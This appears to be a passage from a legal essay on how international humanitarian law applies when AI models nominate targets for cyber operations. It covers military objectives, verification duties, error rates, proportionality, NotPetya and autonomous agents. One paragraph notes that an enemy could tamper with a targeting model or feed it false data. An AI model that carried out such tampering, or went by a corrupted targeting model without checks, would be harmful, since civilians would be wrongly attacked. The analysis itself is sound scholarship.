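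State A's lawyers therefore need to know the planned technique before they can say which rules apply. A target-selection model that outputs only a system's name and a score does not provide that information.

If an operation is an attack, distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply. The depot would probably qualify as a military objective, but the haulage firm that now carries only groceries would not. Suppose State A wiped the firm's booking records because of the model's ranking. On the data view, this would be an attack on a civilian object. It would also be one on the loss-of-function view if the booking system stopped working. On the other two views, it would not be an attack unless it also caused physical damage.

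Fewer rules protect the firm in that case. State A must still take constant care to spare civilians. The Hague Regulations also forbid a belligerent to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and the United States applies that rule to cyber operations that fall short of an attack. Deleting grocery orders would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

However, it is uncertain whether the Hague rule covers the case. Bobenrieth and Watts explain that lawyers usually take "destruction" here to mean destruction of property that a force already controls. States have not settled when an intruder controls a server, or whether locking the owner out counts as seizure.

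### When preparation becomes part of an attack

Neither ranking computer systems as targets nor breaking into one and waiting is an act of violence. The US manual lists mapping a network, securing access to key systems, and implanting access tools or malicious code among the operations that might not count as attacks.

Malware that will later act by itself is harder to classify. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, the general feeling was that laying a landmine is an attack as soon as the mine directly endangers someone. The commentary edited by Schmitt applies the same reasoning to malware with a timer or a trigger, so planting it is an attack if the intended harm is serious enough, even if the malware never activates. Some of the experts thought instead that the attack begins only when the malware activates.

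A back door that waits for an operator's command is less like a mine, because a person still has to decide to use it. If State A leaves that decision to an AI agent, the back door becomes much more like a mine. State A would then have good reason to complete its legal checks before planting it.

An intrusion can also be part of a larger attack. If State A disables an air-defence system so that its aircraft can bomb the site, the rules on attacks apply fully to the intrusion. The Tallinn experts compared this to pointing a laser at a target for a guided bomb. Zavorotko gives an example from October 2022, when the Russian hacking group Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian grid operator during a wave of missile strikes. Zavorotko thinks the blackout would hardly have been noticed by itself, but that it added to the harm the missiles were doing to civilians.

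The ranking comes before any of this, but Article 57 can still apply to it because the article places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If State A ranks systems to disable them, and disabling them would be an attack, the ranking is part of the planning and the planners already have those duties. If State A ranks them for espionage, the duties begin only when someone decides to use the list for an attack, so State A would have to record what each list is for.

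Intruders may foreseeably delete or corrupt data while gaining access to a system, even if they only aim to find weaknesses. The Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that, if data counts as an object, planners have to treat such losses as incidental damage under the rules on precautions and proportionality.

### Intrusions outside armed conflict

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force already applied while State A was mapping State B's networks before the war, but it covers only the gravest operations. According to Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law*, states generally agree that the ban covers cyber operations with effects comparable to a physical act of force, such as causing a train collision or opening a dam above a populated area. Some states would also include operations that cause a loss of function without material damage. Most intrusions fall well short of either threshold, so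 the main restraints on them are the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and the functions of its government. A severely destructive cyber operation clearly violates it. There is no agreement on the criteria or the threshold for a violation when a state conducts subtler operations remotely, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 20*. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate prohibition on cyber operations.

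The rule of non-intervention forbids one state from coercing another on matters that the other is entitled to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. Secretly copying files rarely coerces anyone, and dormant access probably does not either, unless State A uses it as a threat.

These rules barely constrain target selection. They protect states rather than civilians as such, so they do not require State A to separate military systems from civilian ones, verify what the model proposes or weigh civilian harm against an advantage. Tallinn Manual 2.0 takes the view that interfering with inherently governmental functions can violate sovereignty, and it counts key national defence activities among those functions. In peacetime, a model that correctly identified State B's air-defence suppliers could therefore lead State A into a clearer violation than one that mistakenly chose a grocery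 haulier.

Sovereignty also matters during a war because it still protects states that are not fighting. Zavorotko reports for the Lieber Institute that Ukraine's most critical services had moved their data centres to other European countries by the time Russia invaded in 2022. If State B has done the same, the model might give its highest score to a server in a neutral State C. That server could meet the definition of a military objective, but State A would still have to account for State C's sovereignty and the law of neutrality. State A therefore needs to know where each system physically is, which a network scan does not always show.

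## Can a model tell a military objective from a civilian system?

State A's model ranks systems by their relevance to air-defence supply, which is different from their legal status. Suppose State A trains a second model to predict whether each system is a military objective. Its engineers would need correctly labelled examples, so its lawyers would first have to work out what evidence about a computer network would satisfy Article 52(2).

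The Tallinn Manual has rules on distinguishing military objectives from civilian systems. Schmitt explains in *Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the armed-conflict rules and their commentary come from the first edition, so the experts' discussions from 2013 still show where they agreed.

### The two-part test

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if the enemy's loss of all or part of it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

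"Nature" covers things designed for military action, such as a command-and-control network. Evidence of a system's nature is the easiest kind for a model to find, because the system may sit on a military network or run software that only armed forces have. It makes no difference if civilian contractors operate the system.

"Use" covers civilian objects that the enemy has put to military ends. Most of the suppliers that interest State A's commander could qualify only through use. A scan reveals little about use, so State A needs contracts, delivery records or traffic showing that the system serves a military unit now. All the Tallinn experts agreed that a factory making computer hardware or software under contract to the armed forces is a military objective, even if it also makes other things. They also agreed that a factory is not one if the military only occasionally acquires its products.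 They could not settle on a threshold for a factory whose ordinary goods often end up in military use. A model can't resolve that question, and will follow whichever view State A's lawyers took when they labelled the examples.

"Purpose" means intended future use. If reliable information shows that State B is about to buy particular computers for its air force, they become military objectives at once. Past use is not enough, so the haulage firm that now carries only groceries is a civilian object. If State B had only paused the radar deliveries and meant to resume them, the firm would still be a military objective. Evidence of that intention is in orders and plans, and the firm's network traffic might look the same whether the deliveries had ended or only paused.

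"Location" matters little here. It refers to an area of military importance, and the experts did not think an IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network, counts as one.

States also disagree about how direct the contribution must be. A US naval handbook includes industries that sustain a war economically as military objectives, and its supporters would accept a cyber attack on oil exports that pay for the fighting. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that connection too remote. Two countries could therefore give the same oil company's server opposite labels in their training data.

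The second part of the test is harder for a model because the answer depends partly on the attacker's plans. Disabling the crane that loads missiles onto trains may help State A a great deal just before an air raid, but hardly at all once State B has moved its missiles elsewhere. Scanning State B's networks doesn't show when State A's aircraft will fly. The advantage must also be military, so damage to the economy or to civilian morale doesn't count, and it can't be speculative. State A may consider the advantage from a series of related operations, but not from the war as a whole.

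Most of the Tallinn experts thought that attacking an object that is military by nature always offers a definite military advantage, which is the second part of the definition of a military objective. A minority wanted to check this each time. On the majority view, a model could in principle determine the status of an air-defence network from technical evidence alone. If the target is a supplier, someone still has to connect it to an actual operation.

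### Systems with civilian and military users

An object cannot be both civilian and military. Under Rule 101 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, a dual-use system is a military objective, even if most of its users are civilians. The attacker then considers harm to those users when assessing proportionality and precautions. A list of nominated targets could therefore contain only military objectives and still include the systems whose loss would hurt civilians most.

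Much depends on what counts as a single object. The experts agreed that one military router does not turn a whole computer network into a military objective, and that an attacker may target only those parts of a social media service that the military uses. This fits the ICRC's power grid example. But if the attacker cannot tell which route military messages will take through a network, the experts compared the network to a road system and concluded that all of it is a military objective, or at least the parts that military traffic is reasonably likely to cross.

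Under the road comparison, the less State A knows about the routing, the more of the network it may attack. This is awkward, but the duty to verify targets should limit it, because State A cannot skip a feasible check and then use its ignorance to justify the attack.

The experts disagreed about whether a civilian email service becomes a military objective when soldiers use it to write to their families and pay bills. The majority thought it does not. A minority thought it might, because the service supports the morale of the troops. If the soldiers also send militarily useful information, all the experts agreed that the infrastructure carrying it qualifies. A model given only the traffic between a barracks and a mail server cannot tell these cases apart, because the difference is in the content of the messages.

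### When the status is in doubt

Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them to contribute to military action. This rule binds State A and State B because both joined the Protocol.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought the presumption also binds other states as customary law. Others objected that it makes the attacker prove how an object is used, even though the defender has that information. The experts compromised on a rule that requires a "careful assessment" before anyone concludes that such an object has a military use. The assessment should consider how credible and recent the information is, and whether the enemy may have planted it or analysts may have misread it.

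They gave an example close to State A's problem. An informant reports that the military is using a university's computer system, but the planners cannot confirm it. The planners may not attack the system, though they may take measures short of an attack. A high score from a model that had read only the informant's report would not change this, because it would add no evidence.

The law sets no threshold for how much doubt rules out an attack. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, who teaches international law at the University of Exeter, compares the standards that states have adopted. The United Kingdom presumes that an object is civilian only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out attacks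 based on "mere speculation". Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived and argues that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause.

### What the error rate would mean

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well State A's second model performs. Sensitivity is the share of military objectives that it flags, and specificity is the share of civilian systems that it does not flag. The table shows the results of applying two versions of the model to the 100,000 systems on State A's map, of which 1,000 are military objectives. Both versions have a sensitivity of 95 per cent.

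| | 95% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Military objectives flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Military objectives missed | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian systems flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
| Total nominations | 5,900 | 1,049 |
| Nominations that are correct | 16% | 91% |

A supplier could truthfully call the first version 95 per cent accurate, yet about five out of six of the systems it nominates are civilian. Civilian systems outnumber military objectives by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real targets. An officer who picked 200 of the first version's nominations at random could expect 32 military objectives and 168 civilian systems. With the second version, the officer could expect about 181 military objectives and 19 civilian systems.

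State A could improve the list by narrowing the map first. If intelligence reduced the map to 10,000 systems that included all 1,000 military objectives, the first version would flag 450 civilian systems and 68 per cent of its nominations would be correct. These figures are probably optimistic, because the civilian systems left on a narrower map would be those that look most like military suppliers, and the model would be more likely to misclassify them.

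A second check also helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose analysts examine all 5,900 nominations and, like the model, classify 95 per cent of each kind of system correctly. They would keep about 903 military objectives and 248 civilian systems, so about 78 per cent of the remaining list would be correct. This holds only if the analysts' mistakes are independent of the model's. If both rely on the same outdated report, the analysts will tend to approve the model's errors.

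IHL sets no acceptable error rate, so neither 16 nor 91 per cent makes an attack lawful or unlawful. If a nomination from the first version were the only evidence against a system, it would clearly fail Norway's standard. One from the second version would pass, but it is less clear that it would provide "reasonable certainty", given a one-in-ten chance of hitting a civilian system.

The percentages also describe the list as a whole, while the duty to verify applies to each system on it. State A could lawfully use the first version to choose which systems its analysts study, provided they then verify every target properly. It could break the law with the second version if nobody checked a company register and a quick check would have identified many of the 99 civilian systems.

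State A would also have trouble measuring these rates, since it does not know the true status of all 100,000 systems. Testers would need to run the model on about 3,000 randomly chosen civilian systems, without a single mistake, to be 95 per cent confident that specificity was above 99.9 per cent. Analysts are also more likely to have confirmed the status of obvious cases, such as schools and air bases, than of small parts suppliers. Testing the model on those obvious cases would make it look more accurate than it is.

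### Verifying each target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to *ensure* that targets are military objectives because they thought it unrealistic. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a commander may take into account the risk to friendly forces and competing demands on intelligence resources.

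Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker has to gather information, assess how reliable it is and decide whether the object meets the legal definition. The last task, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the information relates to the object the attacker is about to strike. For the air force depot, State A would have to collect and test evidence about the database, classify the database and confirm that the server its operators have entered belongs to the depot.

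The duty applies to each specific object, so establishing that air force depots in general are military objectives does not fulfil it. The duty also continues until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals both state that placing a target on an approved list does not fulfil it.

This creates a problem for weapons that find their own targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user has to assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

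Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found one. If only humans may make the legal determinations, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. Sari therefore rejects the premise. Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but does not forbid those people to carry it out through a machine that meets the standard the law sets for people. If humans can feasibly verify a target with greater confidence, they must do so, other things being equal. But in some cases the military advantage would be lost by the time a human had checked the target, and Sari thinks a capable machine could then do all of the verification.

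The ICRC's approach arguably works where the user restricts the weapon so tightly that everything it could hit is a military objective, such as missiles approaching a warship in an empty sea. Even then, a machine is confirming which object fits the description, so Sari's point about individuation seems right.

### Does this hold for networks?

Sari writes about weapons that apply physical force and treats decision-support systems separately, as does the ICRC. A model that only nominates targets is a decision-support system. State A's officers are still fully responsible for verification, and they can use Sari's four tasks to see what the model has left undone. The model may have gathered information and compared sources, but a name and a score do not confirm that a particular server belongs to the depot.

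Sari's argument matters more for an AI agent that finds its own targets and disables them, and parts of it apply even more strongly to networks. A lorry remains the same lorry while a missile approaches, but a network's owner can reassign an address to another machine or move a database to another server within minutes. An agent that relied on an outdated address might shut down a different customer's system. However, software can often recheck a system just before acting on it, which may be harder for a missile.

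Sari also regards a weapon that carries out the whole targeting process by itself as unrealistic for now, partly because its onboard computing power and connectivity are limited. That obstacle is much smaller in cyber operations, because an agent can run on State A's own servers with access to its intelligence files. The other obstacle Sari mentions, judging the credibility of sources in context, remains.

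The kind of evidence a model uses also matters. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches an area for radar emissions and attacks sources that match a library of hostile systems, so it recognises targets by the feature that makes them targets. The SPICE-250 bomb recognises types of target from learned visual characteristics, which only stand in for the legally relevant facts. A model that looked for a data protocol used only by air-defence radars would resemble the Harpy. A model that looked for suppliers would rely on evidence even further from the legally relevant facts than the SPICE-250's, because the appearance of a stock-keeping program doesn't show whose parts are in the warehouse.

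This supports the ICRC's more practical objection to autonomous weapons, that they poorly handle objects that are military only by use or purpose. The status of these objects depends on context that a general target profile cannot capture. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under such a limit, State A's agent could attack an air-defence network but not a haulage firm, even one carrying radar parts that day.

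Sari's exception for urgent cases should rarely apply to State A's operations against suppliers. Its operators may hold access to a parts factory for weeks before they use it, and no aircrew is at risk while an analyst reviews more evidence. Further probing could alert State B, which is a legitimate military concern, but much of the checking requires no contact with the target. In a planned operation like this, "everything feasible" will usually include having a human look at the evidence.

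### Deception and old data

State B has good reason to mislead the model. It could give a decoy server the name and software of an air force depot, or disguise the real depot as a wholesale grocer. The text a program sends to identify its name and version is very easy to fake. An attack on an isolated decoy only wastes State A's effort, but an attack on a civilian system that State B had disguised as military could do real harm. Sari cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that requires attackers to allow for enemy disinformation when they judge their sources.

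State B could also tamper with the model or its data. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, expects AI-enabled decision-support systems to become important targets for cyber operations because they have new kinds of weaknesses. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has agreed that states developing such weapons must consider safeguards against hacking and false data.

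Information can also mislead because it is out of date. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The Tallinn experts described a civilian air traffic control system that the military uses while its own is under repair. The civilian system is a military objective during the repairs and normally becomes civilian again afterwards, though its hardware has not changed.

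A score produced this morning can be based on a contract that ended last year, so State A's officers need to see both the date of each nomination and the date of the evidence behind it.

### Shared hosting and indiscriminate attacks

One physical server can hold the data of many unrelated customers. State A's model might correctly identify a commercial data centre as the host of the depot's database, and then nominate the data centre as a target. The same data centre could also hold the data of a school and several hundred shops.

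The Tallinn experts considered an attack on the cooling system of a server farm that held both military and civilian servers. Overheating would damage all of them, so the attacker must count the expected damage to the civilian servers as incidental harm and look for feasible ways to avoid it. State A should first check whether its operators can disable the depot's database alone.

If State A does not aim at a specific military objective, its attack is indiscriminate under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. The article also covers attacks that use methods or means that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if it happens to hit some military objectives. An attack that deliberately targets a civilian object breaks the rule of distinction more directly.

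If State A sent destructive software to all 5,900 systems that the first version of its model had flagged, it might argue that it had aimed every copy, because each went to a particular address. But since State A would know that roughly 84 per cent of the addresses belonged to civilians, and not know which, the operation would look much more like firing into a crowd than attacking 950 military objectives.

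Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombarding a town as though several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. The Tallinn Manual has a corresponding rule for cyber attacks. If three of a data centre's tenants are military and State A can reach each of them separately, it should not treat the entire data centre as one target.

The ICRC warns that some autonomous weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, especially if machine learning changes how they work after activation and users cannot understand or predict the results. A high rate of false nominations does not by itself put State A's model in that category, because analysts can still remove the errors before anyone attacks. The errors would be much more serious if the model passed its list straight to an intrusion tool.

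### Could hospitals identify themselves to software?

The law gives medical units special protection, and they have long displayed the red cross or red crescent so that attackers can recognise them. These emblems do not appear in a network scan. The ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem that would mark medical units' data and equipment in a form that software can read.

Liivoja describes the project in a piece for the Lieber Institute. After consulting states and others, the project team concentrated on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. The CCDCOE tested it in its Crossed Swords exercise in 2025. Attackers must be able to check for the emblem undetected, or a military might not check for fear of exposing its operation. Medical units must be able to switch the emblem off if displaying it puts them at risk. The project began moving towards real-world testing and adoption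 in mid-2026.

States could still change the law by adopting a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by using the simplified procedure in Additional Protocol I to revise its annex on medical signals. Liivoja is somewhat hopeful because the change would be largely technical and would not alter the scope of existing protection.

For State A, the emblem would work best as a fixed rule outside the model. If a system displays a valid emblem, the software removes it from the list, however high its score. An officer could still investigate suspected misuse. If the emblem were only one input among thousands, the model might give more weight to evidence of military traffic, which a military hospital would also have.

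The emblem could help software rule out some targets, but its absence would not show that a system is a lawful target. A hospital may have switched the emblem off or never installed it, and the law protects medical units whether or not they display it. Many health organisations will also have no right to use the emblem, because IHL gives the special status only to medical personnel and units that meet its conditions. Their computers would normally still be civilian objects.

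### People as targets

The same analysis of network traffic might lead State A to individual people. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether State A may attack a hacker is a separate question from whether it may attack the hacker's computer.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) examines civilians who use AI in cyber operations. It starts from the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which sets three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. The second condition is met if the act causes the harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.

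Two of the three cases fit the guidance easily. A volunteer who uses a language model to write an attack script and then launches it takes a direct part in hostilities, and so does one who approves each step that an AI agent proposes. In the third case, a volunteer tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them to run on their own. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose which machines to attack, how and when.

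Saito and colleagues conclude that the guidance does not work here. Many decisions lie between the volunteer's act and the harm, and the other route to direct participation assumes a team of human contributors, such as the crew behind a drone strike. The volunteer would therefore remain protected, like people who finance or manufacture weapons. Saito and colleagues find this result hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. It is also unclear when the volunteer's participation would end, because the agents may continue for days without human involvement.

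Someone who plants a mine or releases a computer worm also leaves the rest to a mechanism, and the guidance counts planting mines as direct participation. Saito and colleagues argue that agents differ because they make new decisions, while a mine carries out a decision its user has already made. To measure the difference, they propose a five-level scale of how much the human specified. At level 1 the instructions name the target, the method and every step. At level 3 they name only the target, and at level 5 only a general objective.

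They place their third case at level 5, which seems too high. The volunteer named a particular organisation, which is close to their own example of level 4, where a person sets a scope and the system picks targets within it. They consider level 4 contested but still manageable under the existing guidance. The gap in the law may therefore be narrower than they suggest, and most serious for volunteers who give agents an aim as broad as disrupting an enemy's fuel supply.

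Any of these cases would be hard for a targeting model to classify. It might trace an intrusion to a volunteer's laptop, but the instructions the volunteer gave would usually be stored on that laptop, where they can't be seen from outside. Group membership is a poor substitute for that evidence. The Telegram channel of the IT Army of Ukraine, which organises volunteer hackers, had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of its creation in 2022, and subscribing is not an attack. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires State A to presume that they are.

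State A has a better case against the laptop. If agents running on it are disrupting State A's military supplies, the laptop probably contributes effectively to military action through its use, and disabling it would offer a definite advantage. State A could then attack the machine by cyber means even if the law still protected its owner.

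## Who weighs civilian harm against military advantage?

Even after State A's analysts verify that the air force depot's database is a military objective, proportionality may rule out the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, that harm is the combined loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Rule 113 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same test to cyber attacks.

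The score from State A's model does not account for harm to civilians. Someone has to estimate that harm and then decide whether the military advantage justifies it.

### Which harm counts

Direct harm is what the attack immediately does to the targeted system. Indirect harm is any other foreseeable harm that follows, such as injuries caused by machinery that the system controlled. The ICRC's 2023 factsheet *The Principle of Proportionality* counts both as civilian harm, along with any damage to civilian networks that the attack passes through on its way to the target. The ICRC also counts civilian systems that stop working without physical damage.

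The Tallinn experts agreed that loss of function may count as damage in some circumstances, but they excluded mere inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear. Inconvenience can still lead to harm that counts. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of an attack that interrupts a dual-use power grid in midwinter. The attacker need not count the inconvenience of losing power, but must count foreseeable deaths from cold.

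States disagree about how much indirect civilian harm an attacker must consider. The US law of war manual limits the proportionality assessment to immediate or direct harm, because an attacker can't accurately predict the many remote effects of an attack. Most other manuals have no such limit, according to the CCDCOE's online toolkit, and several expressly require commanders to consider indirect effects. If an attack on a power grid is expected to cause deaths in an emergency ward, the toolkit includes those deaths in the assessment.

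A second disagreement about dual-use systems is whether commanders must count the loss of a system's own civilian use as civilian harm. The manuals of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark treat a dual-use object as a military objective in its entirety. In the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025), Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier of the University of Geneva take this to mean that commanders must count harm outside the object but not the loss of its own civilian use. Their reading may overstate the US position, because the ICRC cites another passage of the US manual for the opposite conclusion.

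An assessment of civilian harm that ignored civilians' loss of the use of a system would exclude most of the harm that cyber attacks do. Kolb and Germanier found only two known cyber attacks that could have damaged their surroundings the way an explosion does, both on steel plants. Attacks that stop a service are far more common. In June 2024, one such attack disrupted blood services at London hospitals, which led to one death and 14 cases of moderate harm.

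### The reasonable commander

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could foresee, not by how it turned out. The standard is that of a reasonable commander, a person with military training and experience who makes good-faith use of the information reasonably available from all sources. For cyber operations, the ICRC reports general agreement that those sources should include technical experts.

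The advantage must be military and can't be speculative, as in the definition of a military objective. It must also be direct, which requires a causal link to the attack. State A's commander could count a delay in radar deliveries before an air raid, but not the hope that the enemy public will tire of the war.

There is no common unit for comparing closed clinics with delayed radar parts. Some delegates raised this objection when states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, and the rule has depended on judgement ever since. It also takes more than a slight imbalance between harm and advantage to make an attack unlawful. The Harvard Manual, an expert manual on air and missile warfare, requires a "significant imbalance".

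Schmitt and Schauss express the judgement as a formula. An attack is unlawful if

Σ (value of each civilian harm × its probability)

is excessive relative to

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it.

The symbol Σ means the commander adds up all the possible harms. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating the formula as arithmetic, since nobody can measure the values precisely. They intend it to show where uncertainty enters the decision.

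Experts disagree about whether to weight harm by its probability. A minority of the Tallinn experts accepted this approach, under which a less likely harm needs less military advantage to justify it. The majority thought that harm counts in full if it is expected and not at all if it is merely speculative. The Harvard Manual's experts set the threshold for expected harm at "more likely than not".

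### A one per cent chance of disabling 400 clinics

Suppose the tool that State A would use on the depot has a 99 per cent chance of harming no civilian system and a 1 per cent chance of spreading and disabling 400 clinics. The median harm is zero, but the mean is four disabled clinics (0.01 × 400).

Under the Harvard Manual's threshold, the commander would count no clinics. Under the Tallinn majority's approach, the commander would count either 400 or none, depending on whether a 1 per cent chance is an expectation or speculation. The experts required more than a "mere possibility" but not certainty, and gave no figure. Schmitt and Schauss would count all 400 clinics but give them less weight because the probability is low. Their approach seems the most sensible here, because it includes a serious known risk without treating the harm as certain.

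But the mean can also mislead, because harm may not rise in proportion to the number of clinics closed. If four clinics close, their neighbours can probably take the patients, but if 400 close at once, there may be nowhere for patients to go. Suppose one patient per clinic comes to serious harm in the small outage and ten per clinic in the large one. Closing four clinics for certain would then harm four patients, while the tool's 1% chance of closing 400 would harm 40 on average (0.01 × 4,000), although both options close four clinics on average. The commander therefore has to assess the harm from the large outage as a whole instead of adding up clinics one at a time.

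Expected civilian harm also depends on how long the outage lasts. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that an attacker who can supply a quick and complete repair may assign the attack a lower expected harm. Any irreversible harm before the repair takes effect still counts.

The commander cannot determine from either number, zero or four, whether the attack is excessive, because neither includes the military advantage. A reasonable commander might accept the risk if the attack would leave State B's radars without spare parts during a major air raid, but reject it if the attack would only delay a routine delivery by a day.

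State A also needs evidence for the 1 per cent figure. It would have to run the tool 299 times without any spread to be 95 per cent confident that the true chance of spread was below 1 per cent. Those trials would be weak evidence unless the test network resembled State B's.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose State A's commander could delay the same radar parts, with equal military advantage, by attacking the depot, a data centre or the parts factory. Attacking the depot would require the tool described above. Attacking the data centre would certainly disable three clinics. Attacking the factory would have a 90 per cent chance of disabling one clinic and a 10 per cent chance of disabling eleven.

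| Target | Median clinics disabled | Mean clinics disabled | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| Data centre | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parts factory | 1 | 2 | 11 |

A model would rank the depot first if it minimised the median, the factory if it minimised the mean, and the data centre if it minimised the worst case. An engineer who picks one of these measures while building the model has made part of the commander's decision, perhaps without either of them noticing.

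### NotPetya

The best-known case of uncontrolled spread began on 27 June 2017, when attackers distributed malware called NotPetya through an update to MeDoc, tax accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It encrypted the hard drives of infected computers, according to the CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, and its victims included the multinational companies Maersk, Merck and FedEx. The United States and the United Kingdom attributed it to the Russian military. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported.

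Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx $400 million, Saint-Gobain $384 million and Maersk $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide total at $10 billion. These sums reflect how far the malware spread, but the proportionality rule has a commander weigh death, injury and damage to objects, so lost sales don't count by themselves. Disabled computers may count, and so would any harm to patients caused by the failure of a hospital's computers. The rule's wording doesn't limit it to civilians in the enemy's territory.

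A lawyer assessing NotPetya might never need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Proportionality concerns incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, and an update to civilian tax software is poorly suited to targeting one. Kolb and Germanier, writing for the Lieber Institute, regard self-replicating malware with unpredictable or uncontrollable effects as inherently indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful whatever the military advantage. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate".

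If the 1 per cent figure for State A's clinic tool is the tested failure rate of a control that normally contains the tool, the commander has a risk to weigh. If it is a guess about code that nobody can contain, State A shouldn't use the tool at all.

NotPetya also illustrates a danger in scoring targets by access and value. State A's model would probably rank a server like MeDoc's very highly because one intrusion there gives access to many other organisations, but that access also makes the harm hard to contain.

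### Could a model do the weighing?

A model might help estimate civilian harm. Tracing which clinics depend on a particular data centre means combining a lot of technical data, and software may do this better than an officer with a network diagram. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) notes that developers and militaries now present AI tools as a way to anticipate such effects. A reasonable commander uses the information reasonably available, so ignoring a well-tested estimate might even be unreasonable.

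But good training data would be hard to find. *Distinction & Proportionality in Cyberwar* (2017) reported that there was no established method for estimating the collateral effects of cyber attacks. Some states have since published their basic procedures for assessing proportionality, but the ICRC finds that they seldom release the details, especially for cyber operations.

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from past results. Margulies describes a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because the records showed them doing well. They had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Similarly, if commanders had taken special care near hospitals in earlier attacks, the records would show little harm there, and a model trained on those records might rate attacks near hospitals as safe.

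Deciding whether civilian harm is excessive is a different problem from estimating it. State A's engineers could subtract a penalty from a target's score for every clinic at risk, but they would first have to decide how much military advantage one clinic is worth. If they set that number themselves, they make a legal judgement on the commander's behalf, and if the model learns it from past decisions, nobody has made that judgement for the present attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against substituting statistical inference in this way for the qualitative judgements that IHL requires.

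Sari argues that a machine may verify targets if it meets the human standard. That argument is harder to extend to proportionality. State A can test whether a machine verifies targets correctly, because a server either belongs to the depot or does not. There is no comparable fact for testing a finding that harm is "excessive". The closest substitute would be to check whether experienced commanders agree with the finding, and they may disagree with each other.

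People also judge badly. Heller (2023) points to human cognitive biases in response to the argument that complying with IHL requires human understanding. These biases are a good reason to give commanders better estimates and check their decisions, but a weaker reason to let a model decide, since the model may have learned from the same people's decisions.

The use of AI may eventually change the reasonable commander standard. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes this standard as relatively subjective, with a significant margin of judgement, and argues that IHL is evolving as militaries adopt AI. If commanders routinely receive numerical estimates of harm, courts and other states may come to expect them, even where the estimates are poor.

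### Judging the attack in advance

A commander may be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage before the software acts. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, agrees that the legal duties apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. But he argues that a commander can restrict when, where and how a weapon operates, and decide whether its use within those limits would be lawful.

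Trumbull imagines an aircraft that finds and destroys armoured vehicles by itself. It recognises them with 99 per cent accuracy, but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The commander can restrict its use to night-time, when the buses are almost certainly empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a real target. These precautions deal with most of the risk, even though the commander still doesn't know which vehicle the aircraft will hit.

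State A's commander could do something similar with an AI agent. Suppose the commander approves 20 databases as targets for a six-hour period before an air raid, after officers have established that no single attack would disable more than one clinic. The commander should then consider the worst case within these limits, which is losing a clinic to disable the least valuable database. If that loss would not be excessive, none of the other 19 attacks would be excessive on its own.

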